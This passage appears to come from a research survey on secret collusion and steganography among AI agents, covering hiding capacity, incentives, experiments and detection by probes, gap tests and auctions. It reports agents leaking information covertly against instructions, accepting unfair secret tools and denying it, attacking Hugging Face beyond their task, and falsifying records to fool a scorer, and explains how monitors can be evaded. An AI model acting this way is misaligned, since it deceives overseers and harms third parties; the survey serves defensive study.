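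Perfect security does not by itself make capacity tiny. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin found that earlier perfectly secure schemes carried a vanishing amount of information per symbol. They proved that agents with a shared key can send much more if the covertext's symbols are independent. Ryabko and Ryabko show that capacity can come as close as desired to the covertext's entropy when each symbol depends on only a limited number of earlier ones.

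Ryabko and Ryabko also show that high entropy is not always enough. Some sources are so complex that any method that hides a fixed number of bits per symbol needs a description that grows exponentially with the length of the text. They suspect that human writing is one of these sources. Two people can agree in advance to send one letter for yes and another for no, but to hide long messages regularly they would need a list of practically every letter anyone might write. A language model removes this obstacle for the kind of text it normally writes, because it calculates the probability of each next *token*, the word or piece of a word it adds at each step.

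*Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) notes that one continuation of a model's text is often far more likely than the rest, so many tokens have little entropy in which to hide a message. Newer methods use more of the available entropy, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) describes one by Yan and Murawaki that uses nearly all of it in tests. Even at a tenth of a bit per token, a 1,000-token report could carry 100 hidden bits.

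Other media can carry far more hidden data. The speech model in Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' tests had an average entropy of 0.35 bits per step. At 24,000 steps per second, a 30-second voicemail can hide at most about 252,000 bits, or 32 kilobytes. The paper's figure of 225 kilobytes for such a voicemail is about seven times this limit, so the intended unit is probably kilobits.

Even a channel too narrow for an ordinary sentence can support collusion. One bit can settle whether Anna or Bruno stands aside in an auction. In the example of the two jobs, one bit from each agent would tell the other its type. Nine bits can identify any of the 493 markets in the FCC's auction, and ten can specify one of 1,024 joint plans.

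These small numbers apply only if the agents already share the list of plans. Explaining a new plan takes many more bits. A hidden channel also doesn't stop the agents from lying to each other or breaking their promises.

### When secret collusion pays

Motwani and colleagues explain when an agent that can hide messages has a reason to do so. They divide an agent's objective into a main goal, such as making an investment portfolio grow, and conditions on how it may pursue that goal, such as not committing fraud. If collusion serves the main goal equally well whether secret or open, and the agent suffers a penalty only when the overseer sees the collusion, then secret collusion serves the agent better than honesty, because it brings the gain without the penalty.

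Motwani and colleagues conclude that honesty beats open collusion. This follows from their two assumptions only if the penalty is also larger than the gain. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 100, open collusion leaves the agent 90 worse off than honesty. With a penalty of only 5, the agent would be 5 better off, so it could profit without secrecy.

If an agent's reward in training depends on the overseer's judgements, training penalises only the collusion that the overseer notices. Training may therefore favour agents that collude unnoticed, because they score better, even if no agent wants to deceive anyone.

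Most secret collusion carries some risk of discovery. If G is the gain from colluding, F the penalty and p the probability that the overseer notices, an agent that cares only about its average payoff will collude when

G > p × F.

With a gain of 10, a penalty of 100 and a detection probability of 0.05, the expected penalty is 5:

| | Gain | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
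| Open collusion | 10 | 100 | −90 |
| Secret collusion, never noticed | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Secret collusion, noticed 5% of the time | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The agents still gain from colluding here. To deter them, the principal would have to raise the detection probability above 0.1 or the penalty above 200. Taking back the gain whenever it catches them would help only a little, since colluding would still leave them 4.5 better off on average.

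The overseer may also punish honest agents by mistake. If it does so with probability α, collusion raises an agent's chance of punishment only from α to p, so it pays when

G > (p − α) × F.

Cachin's measure limits deterrence as well as detection. Under perfect security, the overseer punishes colluders and honest agents at the same rate (p = α), so no penalty, however large, deters collusion. If the relative entropy is 0.01 bits and the overseer punishes 5% of honest agents, it can catch at most 8% of colluders. With a penalty of 100, a colluder then expects to lose only about 3 more than an honest agent, which is too little to offset a gain of 10. A penalty above 335 would be enough, but each honest agent would then expect to lose about 17 and might refuse to take part unless the principal compensated it. If the relative entropy were 0.1 bits, the overseer could catch up to 17% of colluders,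 and a penalty of 100 could be enough.

### What a ban on communication achieves

A principal might try to prevent collusion by forbidding agents to communicate about anything except their task. Such a ban is useful if it leaves the principal fewer side contracts to guard against. But it rules out a side contract only if the agents expect to lose more from being caught than they gain from the contract. If the overseer can't notice breaches, the principal has to design the mechanism as though the agents could talk freely.

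The collusion-proof mechanisms of Laffont and Martimort already meet this standard. In their model, the agents can tell the third party anything they like, so hidden messages don't let them do anything new. Steganography threatens mechanisms whose designers dropped the coalition constraints because they believed the agents could not communicate.

Even a perfectly enforced ban on messages between agents affects only side contracts that need messages. It would not stop agents from always reporting the high cost to a principal that pays them for matching reports. It would make it harder for them to base their reports on both agents' costs, because they would first have to tell each other those costs.

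When detection is weak, the principal can also make collusion less profitable. In the second-price auction with no minimum price, Anna and Bruno gain 30 between them by colluding. If the seller catches them 5% of the time and never accuses honest bidders, it must threaten the pair with a penalty of more than 600 to deter them, even though Anna values the item at only 100. With a minimum price of 70, they gain only 10, and a penalty just above 200 is enough.

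## What language models have been shown to do

An experiment that tells a language model to hide a message measures its ability to do so, but not its inclination. To find out whether agents collude of their own accord, researchers have to give them an opportunity without telling them to take it. An experimenter who gives the sender and receiver a scheme for understanding each other, instead of leaving them to devise one, removes a main obstacle to secret collusion.

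### Hiding messages on request

In 2024 Motwani and colleagues tested these abilities in six models: OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral's Mixtral. In one set of tests, a model and its copy had to settle, without communicating, on the same scheme for hiding messages. The researchers told the models what to do but gave them no scheme. GPT-4 and its copy chose the same simple scheme about 56% of the time and the same complex one about 16% of the time.

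These rates put limits on how predictable GPT-4's choices were. Suppose that the two copies choose independently, and that each picks scheme i with probability pᵢ. The probability that they match is

M = Σ pᵢ²

The match rate M must lie between p² and p, where p is the probability that GPT-4 picks its most common scheme. A match rate of 56% for simple schemes therefore means that GPT-4 picked its most common one between 56% and 75% of the time. For complex schemes, the range is 16% to 40%. But an overseer with its own copy of GPT-4 could guess the sender's scheme as often as the receiver did, because the receiver had no information about the scheme that the overseer would lack.

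In another test, researchers again told pairs of GPT-4 agents to coordinate through disguised messages while an overseer read them. The agents succeeded about 26% of the time. More capable models generally did better, and Motwani and colleagues warn that progress may help colluding models more than it helps an overseer of equal ability.

GPT-4 did badly at the skills that provably secure methods need. It could not carry out standard encryption by itself, and it could simulate its own output probabilities only sometimes and in toy examples. Motwani and colleagues concluded that advanced steganography was out of reach for the models of the time, and that monitoring combined with ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk. They also noted that abilities had risen sharply with GPT-4. GPT-4 could carry out the encryption when it had a tool to run code, so an agent with tools can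 do more than tests of an unaided model suggest.

GPT-4 also passed on information covertly, against its instructions. In a case study, it played an assistant with inside information about a company. Its instructions repeatedly forbade it to share this information and mentioned that an overseer was monitoring its answers. When a user asked for investment advice about the company, GPT-4 refused unless the researchers had supplied background knowledge that it and the user shared but the overseer supposedly lacked, and that could serve as the basis for a code. With that knowledge, it gave the user the information in disguised form.

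The researchers had provided most of the scheme, but GPT-4 decided to use it. Its partner was a person who had asked for help, so the case is closer to a leak than to collusion between agents. Motwani and colleagues present it as a qualitative example, so it can't be used to estimate how often a model would do this.

Zolkowski and colleagues later tested frontier models, the most capable available. *Despite Instructions* summarises their result as showing that models can hide information in ordinary text on request, even if nobody supplies a code. In the insider-trading case, by contrast, GPT-4 needed something to base a code on. The newer result is still evidence only of ability, because the models were following instructions.

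### Signals that grow out of rewards

Agents may also start hiding messages because doing so increases their reward. Mathew and colleagues studied this possibility in *Hidden in Plain Text* (2025). *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) cites their work for the finding that collusion through hidden messages can emerge unintentionally from a misspecified reward, which is one that rewards agents for something other than what its designers want.

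According to *Despite Instructions*, the acting models in one version of this work stayed fixed, while separate learner models read batches of results and rewrote the acting models' instructions. Collusion emerged because it helped with the task. It was therefore trained, in the broad sense that repeated adjustment towards a reward produced both the collusion and the scheme.

This supports the earlier argument that agents can collude secretly without any wish to deceive, as long as collusion helps them earn reward. But Mathew and colleagues were testing whether such pressure could produce hidden signals, so their result does not show how often ordinary training applies it. The 2026 experiments in *Despite Instructions* did not use the outside learner. Some pairs of current models still developed a covert channel when they worked repeatedly at a joint task that rewarded them for sharing a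 secret. They did so without being given a scheme, and against the sender's instructions.

### Accepting an offer to collude

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) examines whether agents choose to collude when offered the means, but does not study steganography. Zeng and Rudzicz offered secret tools to agents in four-player games and told them that the tools were unfair to the other players. One tool was a private channel to a partner, and the other gave both partners secret advice on strategy. An agent that accepted a tool then chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also accepted. Neither faced a penalty for refusing.

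Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and often acknowledged the unfairness while doing so. Only Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer. Their refusals did not survive a change of wording, however. When the offer described the same private tools neutrally, without calling them unfair, both models accepted many of them:

| | Private channel, described as unfair | Private channel, described neutrally | Secret advice, described as unfair | Secret advice, described neutrally |
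|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |

Under the same neutral wording, the two models accepted harmless tools only 0% to 37% of the time, so a general readiness to say yes does not fully explain why they accepted the secret ones. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the secret tools under neutral wording. When only their public report was visible, some of the newer models denied an acceptance that had been recorded.

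Zeng and Rudzicz also tested whether the agents behaved this way only because they were told to win. They removed the instruction to maximise survival and points but kept the rules and the scoring. The eight models whose parameters are public behaved exactly as before. GPT-4.1 still accepted the private channel every time, but its acceptance of secret advice fell from 100% to 14%. The instruction to win therefore explains part of the behaviour in some models and none of it in others. An offer that raised ethical concerns had a stronger effect, cutting acceptance to between 0% and 16% among the larger models, although three of the four smallest still accepted more than half the time.

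GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted every offer of secret advice, but they nearly always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner, and it refused every invitation. As a result, only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers and 5% of DeepSeek-R1's led to an alliance. In Laffont and Martimort's model, too, a side contract between two agents is cancelled if either refuses it.

To see how agents use the tools, Zeng and Rudzicz let four small models keep playing after accepting them. One game was Liar's Bar, in which players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge a claim, and the loser of a challenge faces a growing risk of elimination. Once two players had a private channel, their challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32. They told each other their cards in 80% of their messages and included a pact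 not to challenge each other in 74%. Nothing enforced these pacts, except perhaps the prospect of further games together.

In the other game, Cleanup, players collect apples that stop growing if nobody clears pollution from a river, and they can briefly freeze one another. Players outside the alliance almost stopped cleaning the river and freezing others once the alliance had a tool. Their scores levelled off while the allies' scores kept rising. Rewards became less equal in both games, and more so with the private channel than with the advice.

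The agents chose to accept the private channel and wrote the messages themselves. The secret advice was closer to an instruction, because in Liar's Bar it told partners to spare each other and challenge everyone else. The agents did not need a way to hide their messages in either case, since the experimenters had given them a channel that the other players could not see. The results on how the agents played also come from only three repetitions with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

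### A private channel and no reason to use it

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion among agents that, unlike players in a competitive game, had no obvious reason to collude. All the agents had instructions to pursue the same joint goal on jobs such as dividing software tasks among engineers. The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, which they presented no differently from the public one. They did not tell the pair to collude or give them a scheme for doing so, and the pair could write in plain words.

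Nakamura and colleagues measured both what the pair said and what it did. A language model read the conversations and scored them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. For actions, the researchers calculated each agent's *regret*, the extra reward it could have earned by changing its own choice while all the others stayed the same. The pair's *coalition advantage* is

average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair,

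so it is positive when the pair has come closer than its teammates to the best it could do.

The researchers ran 19 models on ten versions of the task each, with and without the private channel. With the channel, the collusion score, which reflects how the agents talked, rose by 0.51 on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage, which reflects who came out ahead, rose by 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the data are compatible with no effect.

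Even the change in what the agents said may not show much collusion. On one of the judging model's three scales, a score of 2 means "Mild coordination that could be normal cooperation". In an example message from Nakamura and colleagues, an agent claims a task that suits it, suggests others for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicating work, which would look like good teamwork on the public channel. The judging model agreed with the consensus of human readers about as well as an individual reader did, so its scores are not arbitrary, but people too can find it hard to tell collusion from cooperation. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk.

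In a study of 19 models, 11 gained coalition advantage from a private channel. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to gain or lose, 11 or more would gain about a third of the time. When the researchers instructed the pairs of agents to maximise their joint reward, 15 models gained, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The agents' actions therefore show clear evidence of collusion only when the agents were instructed to collude.

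GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception. The researchers extended their test of it from ten versions of the task to 50, and its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They call the result exploratory. They chose this model because it had already shown a large effect in the first ten versions, which the 50 appear to include.

Agents told to collude did not always succeed either. Pairs running the model Kimi K2 planned to favour themselves but passed up choices that would have served them better, even when they could choose before everyone else. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". An overseer that only reads messages would mistake it for successful collusion, and one that only watches outcomes would miss the attempt.

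The damage an instructed coalition did also depended on its members' roles. In a simulated group of hospitals, one agent controlled the shared supplies. Coalitions that included this agent reliably achieved their aims, including deliberate sabotage, while coalitions of only department agents had fewer ways to influence the outcome and sometimes failed.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest case of coordination occurred outside collusion research, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym in July 2026. In this test, an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents communicated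 through a shared internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and came across traces of other agents' activity. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agents soon worked out how to produce the data they were supposed to capture, but they believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained it, although OpenAI had not set up any such check. Hundreds of agents then joined projects to fool this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

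Nobody had instructed the agents to communicate. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Yet of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. No person had asked for this behaviour, but training may have contributed. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some situations, and they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. METR did not investigate this further.

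Nobody had given the agents a shared scheme, but about 95% of those in the attack were copies of a single internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR often saw agents understand messages that seemed too terse to make sense on their own, and suggests that similar models working on similar tasks may share enough context to infer what is missing. GPT-4 and its copy had the same advantage in Motwani and colleagues' matching tests.

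The agents in this incident coordinated where OpenAI had assumed they would act independently, so any guarantee that depended on their independence would have failed. An unsanctioned message board is not in itself steganography, though, and these agents did not disguise their messages as the service's ordinary traffic. They wrote in a clipped shorthand that METR could recognise and sort into categories once it had a copy.

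The agents also organised themselves without payments or enforceable promises. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, which is odd by the standards of the economic models. But many of these agents had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that were running out of budget, and one recruiter argued that its target's score was already spoiled, so the target would lose nothing by helping.

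Some agents tried to deceive an overseer by falsifying records of their actions. METR found such entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the entries it saw were small tests, and whenever the agents gave a reason, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human readers.

METR's account also has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, which ended on 13 July. The investigation did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, but METR relays researchers' reports that these models had been improvising unauthorised boards since at least May. It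 adds that similar boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. Together with the German wiki on which agents passed each other answers, these reports suggest that the July board was not an isolated case.

### What remains undemonstrated

None of these cases contains every element of secret collusion. The table separates what people supplied from what the agents did themselves:

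| | What people supplied | What the agents did | Were the messages disguised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues, ability tests | Instructions to hide messages | Found a matching scheme or evaded the overseer some of the time | Yes |
| Motwani and colleagues, insider trading | A user's request and a basis for a code | Disclosed information against instructions | Yes |
| Zolkowski and colleagues | Instructions to hide information | Hid it without a supplied code | Yes |
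| Mathew and colleagues | A misspecified reward | Developed hidden signals through learning | Yes |
| *Despite Instructions* | A reward for sharing a secret | Developed a covert channel | Yes |
| Zeng and Rudzicz | A contest and an offer of secret tools | Accepted the tools and favoured their partners | No |
| Nakamura and colleagues, uninstructed pairs | A private channel | Talked more suspiciously, with no reliable gain | No |
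| Hugging Face incident | Unsolvable tasks and, by accident, a shared service | Set up a board and planned a joint attack | No |

Agents disguised their messages only when someone had asked for the information or set a reward that passing it on would help them earn. They wrote openly when they decided for themselves whether to coordinate. These cases do not show that agents would, without such a request or reward, both decide to collude against their principal and hide the agreement in ordinary text.

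The gains from hidden messages are also uncertain. The experiments with disguised messages mainly measured whether information got through, and the largest measured gains, in Liar's Bar, went to agents that could talk freely in private. None of these studies had agents check one another's work on a principal's behalf, as oversight by AI systems requires. Because researchers designed most of these situations to make collusion possible, the results cannot be used to estimate how often agents would collude in ordinary use.

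The agents' open messages are only weak evidence that they would not disguise their messages if they had to. Zeng and Rudzicz's players had a channel their opponents could not read, so they had nothing to gain from disguising what they wrote. The agents in the Hugging Face incident could write plainly and still pursue their plans for days. They took more care with the transcripts they expected a scorer to read, and at least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

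## Detecting hidden coordination and acting on an imperfect detector

Reading agents' messages is a weak defence when the agents are good at hiding other messages inside them. An overseer may also be able to examine how a message helps its receiver, how many agents behave together, or what the models compute internally. Each method makes mistakes, so a principal also needs rules that work reasonably well when some suspects are innocent and some colluders go undetected.

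### How much a message helps its receiver

A hidden message is of use to colluding agents only if it changes what the receiver does. Anwar and colleagues therefore compare the receiver with a trusted outsider that has similar abilities but does not know the code. Both attempt the same test task without the message and with it. If R₀ and R₁ are the receiver's scores without and with the message, and O₀ and O₁ are the outsider's, the *steganographic gap* is

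gap = (R₁ − R₀) − (O₁ − O₀)

and the normalised gap is

gap/(R₁ − R₀).

Suppose the message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 80% and the outsider's from 50% to 60%. The gap between their gains is 30 − 10 = 20 points. Dividing by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 20/30, or about 0.67, which means the outsider cannot get two-thirds of the benefit the receiver gets from the message.

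The overseer doesn't need to know what ordinary messages look like, so in principle the gap can reveal even a perfectly secure hidden message. The gap depends on how useful the hidden information is, regardless of how much there is. A single hidden bit used to tell Bruno to stand aside in an auction could produce a large gap, while a long hidden text unrelated to the test would produce none.

To measure the gap, the overseer must be able to intercept the message, replay it to both agents and test their responses without real consequences. The effect must also show up during the test, so a receiver that stored the information and acted on it months later would pass.

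Anwar and colleagues simulated hidden reasoning because current models are poor at it. In each test, a model wrote its reasoning and later read it back, so it was both sender and receiver. In one test, the outsider was an identical model that saw the same reasoning with some of the words encoded. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when the outsider could read every word to 1 when it could read none. In another, GPT-4.1 learned to write encoded reasoning about a program with a secret trigger. Training on more examples increased its advantage over outsiders in recovering the trigger from that reasoning.

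The result depends heavily on the choice of outsider. When the outsider was a smaller model and most words were readable, the gap was negative, because the weaker model had more to gain from the reasoning. The gap was smaller with outsiders based on GPT-4.1 than with those based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because related models can partly decode each other's text. Giving an outsider more time to think also shrank the gap, because it then worked out the code more often.

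A positive gap can arise even when no one has hidden anything. The outsider may be less capable, or may lack the kind of shared context that may have helped agents in the Hugging Face incident understand one another's terse messages. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several outsiders, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is stronger evidence of hiding.

The choice of task also matters. In one experiment, the encoding left numbers readable, so outsiders could still use the reasoning to answer the original questions, and the gap was close to zero. But the researchers had also inserted remarks into some of the texts showing that the model knew it was being evaluated, and the gap was large when the task was to spot those remarks. An overseer that tested only with the original questions would have missed the remarks. Anwar and colleagues recommend using a set of tasks based on the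 specific harms the overseer fears.

Even on the right task, a gap of zero doesn't make a text harmless. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summary alone. The training data favoured one nationality over another, and the model learned to convey the decision through a positive or negative tone without mentioning nationality. The model from before this training predicted the decision from these summaries just as well, with 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. Any capable model could infer the decision from the tone, but a human reader expecting a neutral summary might not have noticed it.

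A receiver that knew about the test could also do badly on purpose. To avoid suspicion, it would have to gain about as much from the message as the outsider did, which is harder if the overseer uses several outsiders or keeps their identities secret.

### Watching agents from outside

An overseer can rarely run such tests on agents it doesn't own. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) considers platforms where agents with different owners interact, such as a procurement site where competing suppliers' agents submit bids. The platform can see messages, tool calls and their timing, perhaps for only some agents, but it has no access to the models or their private instructions.

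Ghanem's proposed detector measures how well an agent's output predicts an outcome, such as who wins a contract, and checks whether shuffling the agents' identities weakens this link. It also looks for unusual wording, regular timing and odd sequences of tool calls. The overseer first runs the detector on groups known to be honest and sets the alarm threshold so that only 1% or 0.1% of them trigger it.

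Honest behaviour can produce some of the same signals. A supplier's bid should predict whether it wins, and a supplier with low costs should win more often. The detector should therefore flag only dependence that exceeds what honest groups show. Its false-alarm rate will hold only if the groups used to set the threshold resemble the ones it monitors.

Nobody yet knows how well this design works. Ghanem labels the figures in the results tables as illustrative placeholders, not measurements of detection or false alarms. Ghanem also derives a limit on detection like the one that follows from Cachin's measure, and shows that it tightens when the overseer sees only some of the messages. If the colluders' messages are independent of one another and the overseer sees a quarter of them, the relative entropy between honest and colluding behaviour falls to a quarter of its full value.

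Agents could evade a detector that judges each session separately by spreading a message over several sessions. To catch this, the overseer would have to keep records of each agent and add up the evidence across sessions.

Adding it up carelessly produces false alarms. An overseer that ran 100 independent tests on an honest agent, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would accuse it at least once with a probability of 63%. Rose and colleagues describe a standard remedy. After each observation, the overseer multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by

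probability of the observation if the agent colludes / probability if it is honest.

Let α be the highest false-alarm rate the overseer will accept. If the overseer raises the alarm only when the total reaches 1/α, the probability that an honest agent ever triggers it is at most α, however long the monitoring lasts. In the earlier example, an agent's reports are long half the time when it is honest and 60% of the time when it hides messages, so each long report multiplies the total by 1.2 and each short one by 0.8. With α at 1%, the total has to reach 100, which takes a colluding agent about 230 reports on average. The guarantee requires the overseer to know how honest agents behave.

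The measured detection rates for text come from simulated groups run by a single operator. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, created committees of three to eight agents, all running Qwen3-14B, which discussed a choice in public for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 runs, some agents had secret instructions to push for the option the evidence did not support. Another 1,900 runs contained no collusion, though in some of them agents coordinated honestly or refused to collude.

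Two language models that read the discussion before the vote caught 10% and 25% of the collusion attempts, at a threshold that flagged 1% of the runs without collusion. Two classifiers trained on the agents' messages caught 18% and 20%. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote, so the text often contained little evidence of collusion.

The detectors looked much better after the vote than before it. A common measure is the *AUROC*, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen colluding case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. After the vote, each of the language models that read the discussion had an AUROC of 0.97, because the votes largely revealed the collusion. Before the vote, when a warning would have been more useful, each had an AUROC of 0.67.

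### Reading several agents' activations

An overseer that runs the models itself can inspect their *activations*, the internal numbers a language model computes as it reads and writes. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to recognise a pattern in these numbers.

Rose and colleagues ran a probe on every agent in a group and combined the scores to decide whether some of the agents were colluding. One way to combine the scores is to take the highest, and another is to compare the two highest with the rest. The best method depends on how many agents collude and how strongly each colluding agent's activations indicate it, and the overseer usually knows neither. No method was best in all of Rose and colleagues' tests.

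The probes were trained on committee discussions and then tested without further training on new tasks, including a card game in which players colluded in public through hidden signals. On each of four models, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00. Language models that read the transcripts could not detect the collusion unless they had examples of the kind of signal involved. Given examples of the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding runs. These results probably overstate the probes' performance somewhat, since an overseer would have to choose a method before knowing which was best.

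The probes transferred only partly to settings where agents had started to collude without instructions. Reading transcripts may also be of little help in those settings. In one of them, agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes.

Mohsin and Rahman attribute the difference to the design of the earlier tests, in which every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. They therefore added "decliners", agents that received the same instructions plus a note that they had decided not to follow them. A probe trained the same way as Rose and colleagues' could not distinguish colluders from decliners. Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction of AcMAS, another published detector, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of decliners.

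They then trained a probe on examples that included decliners. It separated the two groups perfectly, but mostly by reading the instructions and the note, because its performance collapsed when the researchers removed both from the text the model was processing. A third probe learned from agents that had all received the same instructions and could choose whether to join. The table shows how well each probe told colluders from decliners, and what share of attempts it caught before the vote with a 1% false-alarm rate:

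| What the probe learned to separate | AUROC with instructions | AUROC without instructions | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders from honest agents | 0.46 | – | 6% |
| Colluders from honest agents and decliners | 1.00 | 0.61 | 86% |
| Agents that chose to join from agents that refused | 0.93 | 0.73 | 45% |

The drop in the second row was smaller in a code-review task and on two other models, where the AUROC without instructions was between 0.75 and 0.80. Part of the drop may occur because prompts without the instructions are a kind of input that was not in the probe's training data. But in the original runs, the probe flagged 59% of cases in which the colluders had instructions but never acted on them, so it was clearly detecting more than the decision to collude.

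Detecting instructions has limited value, because an overseer with access to a model's activations can often read its instructions too. Agents that decide to collude by themselves are harder to detect, but the evidence on them is more encouraging. The third probe could not rely on the instructions, since all its training examples contained them, yet it caught 45% of attempts. In another test, Mohsin and Rahman trained models to have the goal of colluding, without giving them instructions about it. Their probes identified these agents with an AUROC of 0.995, though the probes may have detected some other trace of that training.

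Even a probe that ranks agents well can fail at a fixed threshold. Mohsin and Rahman cite an experiment by Das and colleagues, who warned colluding agents that a probe was monitoring them. The AUROC barely changed, but the probe caught fewer colluders at the threshold set beforehand. Mohsin and Rahman also found that rewording the agents' instructions could raise the false-alarm rate above the promised level.

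### An auction that serves suspects last

A principal can still use an unreliable list of suspected colluders. Kudva and colleagues use one in their *conditional posted-price auction*, which sells several identical items to bidders who each want one. A classifier first divides the bidders into presumed honest bidders and suspected colluders. The seller sets a price using only the presumed honest bidders' bids, then sells to those who bid above it. The suspects can buy any remaining items at the same price.

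As in Vickrey's auction, the price a winner pays must not depend on its own bid. The seller therefore examines the presumed honest bids from the lowest upwards. With r items for sale, it always examines all but the r highest. It then either stops or looks at the next bid, whichever it expects to give a better result. It commits to a price at least as high as every bid it has examined, so a bidder whose bid affects the price cannot win.

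Suppose there are two items, the presumed honest bids are 100, 60, 50 and 30, and there are ten suspects. The seller examines the bids of 30 and 50, stops, and sets a price of 70. The price can exceed 50 because some suspects may value the items more than the honest bidders do, and a higher price leaves more items for them. The bidder at 100 buys one item, and the other three presumed honest bidders get nothing. If the suspect who values the remaining item most would pay 90, the suspects can pass it to that member and gain 90 − 70 = 20 in total.

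Kudva and colleagues prove that if the classifier makes no mistakes, every bidder does best by bidding its true value, whatever the others do. This includes the colluders, whom the theorem treats as one group with shared profits. They gain nothing by bidding falsely, because their bids affect neither the price nor the number of items left. The auction thus avoids Green and Laffont's impossibility result, which does not apply when the principal knows which agents are colluding.

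When the classifier makes mistakes, honest bidders still do best by bidding truthfully, even if they are under suspicion, but colluders no longer do. Colluders who have escaped suspicion can bid low to bring the price down, and those under suspicion can bid more than their values to take leftover items from honest bidders who are also under suspicion. But if the classifier has correctly cleared at least r + 1 honest bidders, the price cannot fall below the (r + 1)th highest of their bids.

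### Which mistake costs more

Kudva and colleagues conclude that missing a colluder does less harm in this auction than accusing an honest bidder. They measure harm by *welfare*, the total value of the items to the bidders who receive them. A missed colluder that bids zero to lower the price gives up its chance of an item, so at worst the sale goes ahead as though that colluder had stayed away. An honest bidder who is accused has to compete with colluders for the leftover items and may lose one that it values more than they do.

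They express this as a limit on the expected loss of welfare:

loss ≤ F × E[max(0, V − W)]

Here F is the number of honest bidders wrongly suspected, V is the highest value among them, and W is the (r + 1)th highest value among the honest bidders correctly cleared. E is the average over possible values. If F is 3, V is always 95 and W is always 60, the loss is at most 3 × (95 − 60) = 105. The number of missed colluders does not appear in the formula.

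Misses can still do harm, even though they don't appear in the formula. The formula measures the loss against an auction in which the missed colluders never took part, so it doesn't count any value lost through their absence. Welfare also doesn't measure how much the seller earns. When missed colluders push the price down, the seller loses money to the bidders, but welfare may stay the same. If the classifier suspects nobody, the conditional auction becomes an ordinary Vickrey auction. In Kudva and colleagues' simulations, such an auction earned only 39% to 49% of its normal revenue when 90% of bidders colluded.

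The same simulations suggest that the auction's design matters as much as the detector. Kudva and colleagues had 110 bidders compete for 10 items and varied the share of colluders from 10% to 90%. They compared revenue, total welfare and honest bidders' welfare with the results of a Vickrey auction without collusion. The table gives the worst result on any of the three measures, for two assumptions about how bidders' values are distributed:

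| Auction | Uniform values | Exponential values |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey | 49% | 39% |
| Fixed price | 24% | 38% |
| Conditional price, suspects chosen by coin toss | 80% | 57% |

The coin tosses contained no information about who was colluding, yet the conditional auction had the best worst-case result. But the design requires the seller to know how bidders' values are distributed, and its price floor requires enough honest competitors. With one item, the classifier must correctly clear at least two honest bidders, which is impossible when a principal has three agents and two of them collude.

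The same ranking of mistakes may not apply where one missed coalition can do great harm. In the auction, honest bids limit how far colluders can lower the price, and undetected colluders usually have to give up items to lower it. Nothing similar protects a company whose AI reviewers agree to approve a program with a serious security flaw. The reviewers may give up nothing by colluding, and the damage could far exceed the cost of investigating an honest group.

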